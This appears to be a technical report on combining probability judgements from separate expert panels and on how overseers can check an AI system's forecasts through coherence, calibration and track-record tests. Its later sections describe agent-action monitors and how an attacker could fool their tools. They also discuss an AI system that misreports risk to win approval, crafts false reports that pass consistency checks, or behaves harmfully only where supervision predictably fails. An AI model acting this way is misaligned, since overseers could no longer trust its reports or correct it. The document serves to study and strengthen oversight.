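Suppose a record lists the number of storms and the number of repairs for each past year. The likelihood splits, because the meteorologists can use the storm counts and the engineers can use the number of repairs per storm. If the record lists only repairs, the likelihood doesn't split, because many repairs in a year could mean many storms or a few very damaging ones. The panels then can't interpret the record separately.

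An example adapted from Smith and colleagues shows the problem that arises when one observation bears on the quantities two panels are estimating. One panel estimates the share of food batches that are contaminated, and the other estimates the share with safety controls too weak to catch contamination. A batch endangers the public if it has both faults, which occur independently. Each share is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, so each panel's average is 30% and the chance of both faults is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

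An inspector then finds that 5 out of 100 batches had both faults, but doesn't record how many had only one. This result is likely if one share is 10% and the other 50%, and very unlikely otherwise. The chance of both faults is now about 5%. But each panel's average is still about 30%, because neither knows which share is the high one. Multiplying their averages still gives 9%, as it did before the inspection.

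The panels also can't update separately from then on. If the first panel later learns that half of all batches are contaminated, the second should conclude that only 10% have weak controls, even though it has no new evidence about controls.

In another of Smith and colleagues' examples, 50 of 100 batches have the first fault and 50 have the second, but only 5 have both. Each panel sees only the total for its own fault and estimates that fault's chance at one half, so the system's estimate for both faults is 25%, compared with 5% in the full record. Smith and colleagues present this as a danger of letting panels update separately on shared data. I think the problem is the agreed structure, which treats the two faults as independent once their shares are known. Under that assumption only the totals matter, so someone who saw the whole record would also calculate 25%. The assumption doesn't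 fit the record, since it implies that about 25 batches should have had both faults, but neither panel could discover this from its own total.

Smith and colleagues recommend a protocol for deciding which evidence may enter the system, much as Cochrane reviews use fixed standards to select medical studies. The protocol excludes evidence that would link the panels' quantities from the calculation, though people can still use that evidence to check the results. This keeps the system coherent, but in the first food example it would exclude the inspection, which is the most direct evidence available about the danger to the public.

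Panels can also be linked because their models contain the same variable. Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, give the example of flooding, which can disrupt both food production and distribution. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood, and production and distribution each fail independently with a 50% chance in a flood and never fail otherwise. Each panel reports a 5% chance of failure. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. Barons and colleagues recommend making flood risk a separate part with its own panel. The other two panels then use its forecast as an input and report what would happen with and without a flood.

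### Sharing only part of a model

The coordinator can often calculate the expected score even if the panels' quantities aren't fully independent. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, write this score as a polynomial whose terms are products of quantities from different panels. The coordinator only needs the average of each product to equal the product of the panels' averages.

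Suppose the accountants are unsure about the 2 in their formula, so the cost is TR², where T has a mean of 2. The expected cost is E(T) × E(R²) = 50 as long as T and R² are uncorrelated. For example, T might be 2 in a year with 1 repair, but equally likely to be 1 or 3 in a year with 7. T and R are then dependent, but the expected cost is still 50. If T were instead 1 in a year with 1 repair and 3 in a year with 7, the expected cost would be 74.

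Calculating the variance from the panels' averages also requires that E(T²R⁴) = E(T²) × E(R⁴). This condition fails even in the case where T and R² are uncorrelated. In that case the standard deviation of the cost is 59, but a coordinator who multiplied the panels' averages would get 54.

The panels therefore need to agree only on the conditions that the score requires. They don't have to share the rest of their models, including the shapes of their distributions. The tradeoff is that the system provides a score for each policy but not a complete joint distribution that could answer other questions.

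Leonelli and colleagues apply this method to a small model of free school meals. In the model, pupils' health affects their education, social cohesion and the cost of the policy, and education also affects social cohesion. Each panel scores its own outcome with a quadratic formula. If the total score is a weighted sum of these four scores, the polynomial has 36 terms. If the total also includes products of the scores, the polynomial has 3,869 terms, and one of the health panel's quantities appears to the eighth power instead of the second.

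Software can list the terms almost instantly, but the panels still have to supply the numbers. A panel with a full probability model can calculate an eighth moment easily. People who rely on judgement would find it much harder, because high moments depend mainly on rare extremes. The two repair forecasts in the table have the same mean and variance, but their eighth moments differ by a factor of 28. This difficulty is a good practical reason to keep the scoring formula simple.

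With the simpler formula, the model gives a score of 1.87 for making more pupils eligible, 0.62 for no change and 0.51 for making fewer eligible. The inputs are illustrative, so the scores demonstrate the method but are not evidence about school meals.

### Nuclear emergencies and UK food security

European countries responded to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident in different and often conflicting ways. To avoid such conflicts in future, European institutes built RODOS, a computer system to help decide how to protect the public after a nuclear accident. Separate modules forecast the release of radioactive material, its spread through the air, and the exposure of people, animals and plants. RODOS compared strategies by their estimated effects. In a sample output that Smith and colleagues reproduce, relocating 706,000 people prevents 3,200 fatal cancers and costs 28 billion roubles, while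 relocating only 20,000 and protecting the others by different means prevents 650 and costs 15 billion.

Some modules used statistics, but many gave a single forecast with no measure of uncertainty. Research groups later developed probabilistic versions of several modules, but progress was patchy and these versions needed much more computation. Each module ended up passing only a vector (a list) of means to the next, so the uncertainty was lost. For example, suppose people should leave an area if the radiation dose there exceeds 10 units, and the dose is equally likely to be 2 or 14, depending on the wind. A module that receives only the mean of 8 will treat the area as safe, although there is a 50% chance that it isn't.

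In *Eliciting Probabilistic Judgements for Integrating Decision Support Systems*, Barons, Wright and Smith call RODOS valuable but identify two main weaknesses. It could recommend a policy that was slightly better on average but far more uncertain, and it gave only snapshots of a developing emergency. The full treatment of uncertainty came later, as a theory rather than a working system like RODOS.

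The same research group then began to apply the theory to food security in the UK, working with Warwickshire County Council. The council wanted to know how different ways of making budget cuts would affect households that struggle to afford food. Local officials chose four outcomes to score: education, health, social unrest and cost. In 2015 the complete system was still a proposal, but the researchers had planned the panels and the links between them, and had built prototype models for about 40% of the food categories in a typical shopping basket.

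One of their examples shows how the system would use the variances that RODOS discarded. The outcome is the percentage of pupils who pass at least five school exams with good grades, including English and maths. If the forecast is normal and the council is averse to risk in a standard way, the best policy is the one with the highest value of

mean − ½ × c × variance,

where c measures the aversion to risk. With c = 0.1, a policy with a mean of 60 and a variance of 100 scores 55. One with a mean of 58 and a variance of 20 scores 57, so the council should prefer it, although a system that passed on only means would choose the other.

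In 2020, Barons, Fonseca and colleagues presented a "proof of concept" system for comparing policies on household food security across the UK. A proof of concept can show that the calculations are feasible, but not that the forecasts are accurate. Smith and colleagues had suggested testing the agreed structure by comparing the predicted effects of each policy with what happened, but left the details for future work.

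Barons, Wright and Smith say that such systems also require everyone involved to want to act as a single unit and to agree on who is the expert on what. They note that many public bodies instead work like a court, where one side argues for a policy and the other against it. In that setting, an integrating system could support only one side.

### Joint events with unknown dependence

Sometimes each source can give a probability for its own event, but nobody knows how the events are related. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, which fail with probabilities of 2% and 3%. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. It can't be more than 2%, because both can't fail more often than the first one does. It would be exactly 2% if whatever disables the first safeguard, such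 as a power cut, always disables the second too. In general, for two events with probabilities p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

The upper limit is 33 times the figure for independent failures, and adding more safeguards may not lower it. If ten safeguards each have a 2% probability of failing, the probability that all of them fail could still be 2%.

The coordinator can remove this uncertainty by asking how likely the second safeguard is to fail when the first has failed. If the answer is 30%, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%. An engineer might estimate this conditional probability by testing the second safeguard under the conditions that disable the first.

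For more complicated combinations, a computer can find the limits by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under given constraints. It treats the probability of each combination of events happening or not happening as an unknown, then finds the highest total probability of the bad combinations that is consistent with the reports. The number of combinations doubles with each added event, so 30 events have more than a billion.

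*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file access. Before each action, a monitor calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action would break a security policy, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

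In one example, an agent is about to send the contents of two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the first message a 45% chance of containing confidential information and the second a 25% chance. A monitor that checks each message against a 50% threshold would allow the action. But the probability that at least one message is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 45% + 25% = 70%. A monitor that applies the threshold to this upper limit would block the action. It would also do so if the second message were confidential only when the first was, even though the true probability would then be only 45%.

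The failure rates of the agent's tools come from tests. If a tool for removing personal data makes no mistakes on 100 test files, its failure rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Suppose the agent uses this tool on a file that has a 10% chance of containing personal data. If the tool's failures are independent of whether a file contains personal data, the chance that personal data gets through is at most 0.3%. But the tool might fail mainly on files that contain such data, so the safe limit is 3%.

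The exact calculation becomes too slow as the number of events grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single events and pairs of events. They prove that the result is never below the true upper limit. The result may be higher, in which case the monitor will block some actions that the exact calculation would allow. They report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on standard tests of agents.

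The guarantee holds however the failures are correlated, but it assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this assumption could be reasonable if the tools receive only trusted inputs or can resist manipulation, but they don't test it. If an attacker can write a document that reliably fools the removal tool, the tool's 3% limit would be wrong, and so would the limit calculated for the whole action.

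## Checking an AI system's probabilities from the numbers alone

An overseer may be a worse forecaster than the AI system it has to check. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models were generally worse forecasters than people until 2024, when several studies suggested that systems built on them could rival the crowds on forecasting websites. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes the combined forecasts of several models as rivalling those of groups of people. So an overseer whose own forecast differs from the AI system's can't conclude that the system is wrong.

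Some proposals for safe AI depend on a system giving honest probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a safety argument for a predictor that people could ask about future harms, trained to give the correct Bayesian answer instead of the one users want to hear. An overseer who can't see the system's evidence can still test its probabilities. The easiest tests require only its answers to related questions, while the most demanding require knowing the actual outcomes.

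### Bets that win whatever happens

A set of probabilities is coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. In 1937 de Finetti published a theorem that makes this testable: the probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can place bets at those odds that guarantee a profit. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one case the answers were 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two smaller ranges add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a bet that pays a third of a unit on each smaller range, for a total of 0.2611, and sell a bet that pays the same amount on the full range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor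 collects a third of a unit and pays out the same amount. Otherwise none of the bets pay. Either way, the bettor keeps the 0.0111 difference in price.

With more events, the best bets are harder to spot, so Andrews and Sarkar find them by linear programming. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, negative for a bet against it, to maximize the profit in the worst outcome:

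minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could increase the profit indefinitely by making the same bets larger. The maximum profit is also a distance, the smallest number t such that changing each probability by at most t can make the set coherent. In the example, the overseer could raise both parts by 0.0111 and lower the whole by 0.0111, so that the parts add up to the whole, 0.8056.

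Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because de Finetti's theorem is an "if and only if", no other test of coherence will find a fault in a set of answers that gives the bettor no guaranteed profit. Checking only that the probabilities of opposites add up to 1 can miss other faults.

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on 100 stock-date pairs. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, each in a separate session. The bettor made an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of that. The average profit against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, was 0.1994, which means that on average at least one of its 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than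 GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were both released about a year later, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a newer system is more coherent.

How the overseer asks makes a large difference. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, its incoherence almost vanished. An overseer should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, since otherwise it may learn little except that the system can make a list of probabilities consistent. Incoherence rose, sometimes tenfold, when the person asking mentioned something irrelevant, such as that their phone battery was at 70% or that they felt optimistic about the stock. Random variation between answers was not the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts.

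Questions with more logical connections also exposed more incoherence. Adding questions about two stocks together raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase is inevitable with a larger set, because a bettor can always ignore the extra events, but Andrews and Sarkar also found an increase when they kept the number of questions fixed. An overseer who wants to compare two systems should ask both the same questions.

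These checks don't require knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for probabilities about trading days two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. An overseer could run the same check on a question about a disaster that may never happen.

### How closely consistency tracks accuracy

A forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. Among their fifteen models, however, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between the bettor's profit and the Brier score was 0.91, although the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216 while the profits differed by a factor of about 100. Some of the models may have seen the period's stock prices in training, which could have improved both measures, but the narrow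 range of Brier scores suggests that none of them had memorized much.

Paleka and colleagues studied the link more directly, using questions about real events and ten separate checks. They treat each probability as a price that a trader can move. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. A trader who moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 earns about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count any guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 as a failure.

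The logarithm penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give the trader 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs. The logarithmic version seems better suited to rare disasters, because those answers imply a chance of either 1% or 11% for the opposite event.

The table shows how strongly inconsistency on some of the checks correlated with the Brier score across models. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The market questions came from two forecasting websites, and a language model wrote the news questions from articles.

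| Check | Condition | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Both events | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
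| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The expected-evidence check is the first identity of this report applied to imagined evidence. If a system gives a merger a 60% chance should a court approve it, a 30% chance should the court object, and a 50% chance of approval, it should give the merger 45% now. It is disappointing that this check had so little to do with accuracy. (The correlation depends on how one measures inconsistency. With the other measure that Paleka and colleagues tried, it was 0.77 on market questions and 0.06 on news questions.)

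Some checks may be too easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues note that a system that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. An overseer with time for only a few questions should probably use them for the conditional check.

The correlations come from a small group of models, all from 2024. Paleka and colleagues accept that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They found that a model's error rate on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score on the same two sets of questions. The ten checks together were therefore only slightly more informative than the exam. Even the better models often failed the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs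 in both sets.

When Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the trader's corrected prices, the new forecasts were more consistent on the check used to correct them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Training a model for accuracy does seem to make it more consistent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced the trader's profits, although nobody had trained it for consistency. A good consistency score is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy if the developers used the same checks in training.

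### Conditional answers and decisions

Answers to conditional questions can contradict each other even when the system never states an overall probability. Suppose an AI system gives these answers about storms and power cuts:

- If there is a storm, the chance of a power cut is 50%.
- If there is no storm, the chance of a power cut is 10%.
- If there is a power cut, the chance that there was a storm is 50%.
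- If there is no power cut, the chance that there was a storm is 20%.

The answers are inconsistent, although each looks reasonable on its own. The first two imply that a storm multiplies the odds of a power cut by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, while the last two imply that a power cut multiplies the odds of a storm by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1. These multipliers must be equal, because both are the same ratio of the four joint probabilities. The answers would be consistent if the last one were 10%.

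*On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) proves a general version. Suppose a system can give the probability of any x given any y and of any y given any x, and none of these is zero. The answers fit some joint distribution if and only if

P(x₁|y₁) P(y₁|x₂) P(x₂|y₂) P(y₂|x₁) = P(y₁|x₁) P(x₁|y₂) P(y₂|x₂) P(x₂|y₁)

for every choice of two values of x and two of y. Any joint distribution satisfies the equation, because multiplying both sides by P(x₁)P(x₂)P(y₁)P(y₂) turns each into the same product of four joint probabilities.

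The result matters because x and y can each stand for a long list of facts. The linear program for Dutch books has to consider every combination of those facts, so it soon becomes too slow. With this result, if the system is inconsistent, two values of x and two of y are enough to prove it, and the overseer needs only eight of the system's answers to check the proof. The four values may still be hard to find, so a system could be inconsistent on questions that nobody thinks to ask.

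The overseer can also compare the system's probabilities with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose asking a language model for both and checking whether they agree. Suppose a flood would destroy equipment worth 20 and moving the equipment costs 4. Moving it is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 4/20, or 20%. If a system says 30% and then recommends leaving the equipment where it is, it is acting as if the chance were below 20%. The overseer can't tell from this mismatch whether the stated probability or the decision better reflects what the system would do elsewhere, and the test works only if the system is trying to minimize the costs it was given.

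### Revisions over time

An overseer who asks the same question every week, or gives the system new documents one at a time, receives a series of reports. The first identity implies that a calibrated source's next report should equal its present one on average. The second determines how much the reports should move.

Write p for the present report and q for the next one. The source's uncertainty about the event is p(1 − p) now and will be q(1 − q) after the revision. Since q averages p, the average of q² is p² plus the average of (q − p)². Therefore

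E[(q − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)].

The expected squared movement in a single revision equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and adding up the revisions gives the same equality for a whole series. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this identity to build a test of whether people revise their beliefs rationally.

Suppose an AI system's reports on a question are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The squared movements are 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.09, which add up to 0.26. The uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. The total squared movement is 0.10 more than the drop in uncertainty, and the two should be equal on average.

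This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the system. Evidence can point one way in one week and the other way in the next, and a calibrated source has to follow it. To see what the excess measures, subtract the fall in uncertainty from the squared movement for a single revision. The result simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − q).

This is positive when the report moves towards one half and negative when it moves away. In the example, the drop from 0.7 to 0.4 contributes 0.12, the rise from 0.4 to 0.6 contributes 0.04, and the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 contributes −0.06. A calibrated source will sometimes move towards one half, but nobody should be able to predict that it will.

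An average excess above zero over many questions means that the source overreacts and later reverses part of its revisions. If a system alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, its squared changes add up to 0.40 over ten revisions, but it becomes no more certain. An average below zero means that the source reacts too slowly. If its reports often run 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, the squared changes add up to only 0.04 while the uncertainty falls by 0.16, and the overseer could improve on the reports by predicting another change in the same direction.

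The number of questions needed is manageable. For a calibrated source that moves from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3 and then learns the outcome, the excess has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.18. With that much variation, an average excess of 0.10 would be three standard errors from zero after about 30 independent questions. Running the same question 30 times would not count as 30 independent questions, because each run would contain the same news.

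Researchers have begun to apply such tests to language models. Andrews cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that models' beliefs violate the martingale property when resampled and reduced the violations with further training.

A constant bias passes this test. If every report is 10 percentage points too high, the errors cancel when the overseer subtracts one report from the next. To detect a bias, the overseer needs something to compare the reports with.

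### Comparing two sources

Two calibrated sources can disagree because they may have different evidence, but there is a limit to how often they can disagree strongly. If one gives an event a probability of at least 90% and the other gives it at most 10%, one of them will have been confidently wrong whatever happens.

When a calibrated source gives an event a probability of 90% or more, the event fails to happen at most 10% of the time, and when it gives 10% or less, the event happens at most 10% of the time. A calibrated source is therefore confidently wrong on at most 10% of all questions. When two calibrated sources strongly disagree, with one giving 90% or more and the other 10% or less, one of them must be confidently wrong, so strong disagreements can occur on at most 10% + 10% = 20% of questions.

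Two calibrated sources can reach the 20% limit. They do so if both always say 90% or 10%, each is wrong on a tenth of the questions, and they never make a mistake on the same question. For reports of 99% and 1%, the same argument gives a limit of 2%. The limit is also lower if the sources are rarely confident. If each reports at least 90% or at most 10% on only 30% of questions, they can strongly disagree on at most 0.1 × (30% + 30%) = 6% of questions.

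The overseer can apply this test before any question resolves. If an AI system and a panel of experts strongly disagree on 30 of 100 separate questions, at least one of the two is almost certainly miscalibrated, because if the true rate of strong disagreement were 20%, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing so many. The test doesn't show which one is miscalibrated. The two don't need to be equally well informed, so an overseer who knows much less than the AI system can compare its forecasts with their own, as long as the overseer's forecasts are calibrated.

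For estimates of quantities, the average difference between two sources can expose a bias quickly. In the running example, A's reports have a variance of 60, B's have a variance of 50, and their covariance is 30 if the two have independent errors. The difference between the reports then has a variance of

60 + 50 − 2 × 30 = 50,

and a standard deviation of 7.1. The actual reports, 60 and 56, differ by 4, which is unremarkable. But suppose A is an AI system that adds 10 to every estimate. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 7.1/√n, and 10 is three standard errors once n reaches (3 × 7.1/10)² = 4.5. Five questions are enough.

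The overlap affects the number of questions needed but can't raise it much. At the lowest covariance that the two variances allow, 5.5, the difference has a variance of 99 and nine questions are enough. At a covariance of 50, one question is enough. Small biases take many more questions to find, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the bias. With a covariance of 30, a bias of 2 would take 113 questions.

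The overseer may not need B. It could wait for the outcomes, or it could compare A's average report with the prior, since by the first identity a calibrated source's reports average to the prior.

| A's reports compared with | Standard deviation of the difference | Questions needed to detect a bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | 7.7 | 6 |
| B's reports | 7.1 | 5 |
| The outcomes | 6.3 | 4 |

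The prior does nearly as well as B even though it contains no private evidence, but the comparison with the prior relies on the prior being right. Suppose everyone thinks that such quantities average 60 when they really average 50. A gives the prior a weight of 40%, so its estimates average 54, which looks like a bias of −6 compared with the prior. B gives the prior a weight of 50%, so its estimates average 55. An overseer who compares A with B sees a difference of only 1 and doesn't blame A for the prior's error.

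### Resolved outcomes

A source that always reports the prior gives coherent probabilities that never change and never differ much from those of other sources. The overseer therefore needs outcomes to find out whether an AI system's probabilities add any information to the prior.

A calibration curve shows how often events happened at each level of reported probability. Suppose an AI system gave 500 events a probability of 80%, and 300 of them happened. It gave another 500 events a probability of 20%, and 100 of them happened. The curve matches the reported probability at 20%, but at 80% it is 20 points lower, because only 60% of those events happened.

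Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, summarize such a curve by the expected calibration error, the average gap between report and frequency, weighted by how often the source gives each report. Here it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. They also prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the calibration error is at most ε, someone who treats each forecast as the true probability does at most 2ε worse than someone who uses the same forecasts in any other way.

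The Brier score combines calibration with how well the source separates likely events from unlikely ones. For the 1,000 forecasts it is 0.22, which splits into two parts:

- 0.02 from miscalibration, the average squared gap between report and frequency (0.5 × 0.2²);
- 0.20 from the uncertainty that remains within the groups (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

An overseer who reads this system's 80% as 60% removes the part of its error that comes from miscalibration. A forecaster who gave every event a 40% probability, the overall frequency, would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24, so the miscalibrated system is more useful. Collina and colleagues show in general that correcting a model's calibration can only lower its squared error, if there are enough outcomes to estimate the correction.

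Yes-or-no outcomes are much noisier than the quantities in the running example. If a system's 70% forecasts are 10 points too high, the overseer needs about 190 of them to resolve before that gap equals three standard errors. The questions must also resolve after the system's training ends, because otherwise the answers may be in its training data. Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns from after the release of GPT-OSS-120B for this reason.

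Good calibration overall can hide large errors for particular groups. In a hypothetical example from Collina and colleagues, 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a group of at-risk patients develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If there are equal numbers of women and men, a model that gives everyone a 50% risk is calibrated overall, but its estimates are 30 percentage points too low for women and 30 too high for men. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within each of a chosen list of groups. The groups can overlap, so an overseer can also check forecasts by topic, time horizon or who asked the question.

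Even a long list of such tests can fail to expose a single forecaster who knows nothing about the subject. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) cites a result that Sandroni published in 2003. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass a test based on outcomes, then some forecasting method will also pass it without any knowledge of the subject. Later researchers found that tests comparing two forecasters can distinguish an informed one from an uninformed one. If one forecaster repeatedly says 30% where the other says 60%, they can't both be right, and enough outcomes will show which is wrong.

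### Turning a disagreement into a correction

Roth and colleagues use the same idea to improve the forecasters. They consider two models that predict the same outcome for individuals, such as whether each patient will fall ill within a year. No one can observe a patient's probability of falling ill, only whether the patient does. Two models can therefore disagree about thousands of patients while having the same overall accuracy, in which case their accuracy doesn't show which one to believe.

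Outcome data can show which of two sources gives forecasts closer to the actual rate in a group of cases. Suppose a hospital has outcomes for 10,000 patients, along with forecasts from an AI system and an older formula of how likely each patient was to fall ill. The two forecasts differ by more than 10 percentage points for 2,000 patients, and the overseer splits these patients according to which forecast is higher. The AI system's forecast is higher for 1,200 of them, averaging 45% compared with the formula's 25%. If 30% of the 1,200 fell ill, the AI system's forecasts were 15 points too high on average and the formula's were 5 points too low.

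The overseer then subtracts 15 percentage points from the AI system's forecast for every patient in that group. This lowers the system's Brier score by the group's share of all patients times the square of the correction, or 0.12 × 0.15² = 0.0027. The overseer repeats this with the corrected forecasts, each time changing whichever model has the larger error, until the two models disagree about only a small share of patients.

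Roth and colleagues prove that this can't go on for long. Suppose the models differ by more than ε for at least a share α of patients. One of the two groups must contain at least half of those patients, and the models' average forecasts for that group differ by more than ε. At least one model must then be wrong about the group's average by more than ε/2, so correcting the worse error lowers a Brier score by at least

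(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The procedure rounds its corrections, which reduces the guaranteed improvement from each one to αε²/16. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. In the hospital, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, each correction lowers the models' combined Brier score by at least 0.000125. If both models start with a Brier score of 0.15, there can be at most 2,400 corrections. This limit is loose, since the first correction alone lowered the combined score by more than 20 times the minimum.

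This method suits an overseer because it needs only each model's forecasts and the outcomes, not access to the inside of either model. The number of cases required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. The method can also be used when two sources interpret the same evidence differently and so have no common prior to subtract, because they can still agree to accept the frequencies in a large group.

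Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their probabilities are the true ones. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. If two models both give every day a 50% chance of rain, neither can be used to refute the other, even though the true probability for each day was always 0 or 1. A more accurate forecaster would disagree with them, and that disagreement could be used to improve them. An overseer therefore gains more from a second source that works differently from the AI system than from one that resembles it.

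The procedure also requires many past cases of the same kind as the new ones, so it would not help with a one-off question such as whether two companies will merge. Even after the procedure, the models' forecasts still conflict for some individuals. Roth and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a panel of experts, which is practical for an institution because there are few of them, or using whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

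## What the numbers cannot show an overseer, and what else to ask for

A company asks an AI system how likely a new product is to cause a serious accident. The system answers 2%, although 10% of similar products have caused one. It may have studied the design and found good evidence that the product is unusually safe, in which case the right estimate is 2%. Or it may have no evidence and answer 2% because low figures win approval, in which case the right estimate is still 10%.

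The overseer receives the same report either way, so any rule that uses only reports must give the same answer either way. The coins that may differ posed a similar problem, but there the reports left out the evidence, and here they leave out a fact about the source. If the overseer gives probability t to the system having good evidence and reporting it honestly, the estimate is

t × 2% + (1 − t) × 10%.

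The risk is 2.8% if t is 0.9 and 6% if t is 0.5. If the company should cancel any product with a risk above 5%, it should cancel this one if t is below 0.625, but the report doesn't include t.

Asking for more numbers won't help an overseer if the system can work out what an honest source would send. The system can supply a variance, a sample size and a guess at other sources' reports that are all consistent with a reported probability of 2%. Coherence and calibration checks can catch careless misreporting, but a system that chooses its false reports with care can pass them.

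The overseer also has to choose t after hearing the report, because the report may be a reason for suspicion. Suppose an honest system would report 2% for only a tenth of such products, while a system seeking approval would report it every time. An overseer who was 90% sure of the system's honesty before hearing the report should then be only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10) = 47% sure, which gives an estimate of 6.2%.

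The 10% in the formula is also an assumption, and it is right only if misreporting is unrelated to the risk. If the system tends to misreport when a product is dangerous, so that the chance of an accident given a misreport is 50%, the estimate with t at 0.9 rises from 2.8% to 6.8%.

### Relying on a track record

The overseer can try to estimate t from the system's past forecasts. Suppose the system gave each of 29 earlier products a 2% chance of causing an accident, and none of them caused one. If each product's chance had been 10%, there would have been a less than 5% chance of seeing no accidents. So even a short record can show that the system's 2% forecasts usually improve on the base rate.

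An overseer can't tell from a source's track record whether its current forecast is like its earlier ones. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a system trying to subvert supervision might act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. Such a system could build an excellent record on questions whose answers people can check.

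Rare failures are hard to rule out even when a system isn't hiding them. If it fails once in every 1,000 trials on average, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. The overseer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
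|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These figures assume that the trials are independent and that future cases will come from the same mix as the tests. Suppose the system fails only under a condition that holds in 1 of every 10,000 test cases. There is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 tests will include the condition, in which case the system will pass them all. If the condition holds in every real emergency, the system will fail in all of them.

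AISI wants researchers to find ways to estimate such probabilities without first observing a failure in a sample, a problem that Wu and Hilton posed in 2025. Their version assumes access to the model itself and a formal description of the inputs it will receive, but an overseer who has only the model's answers has neither.

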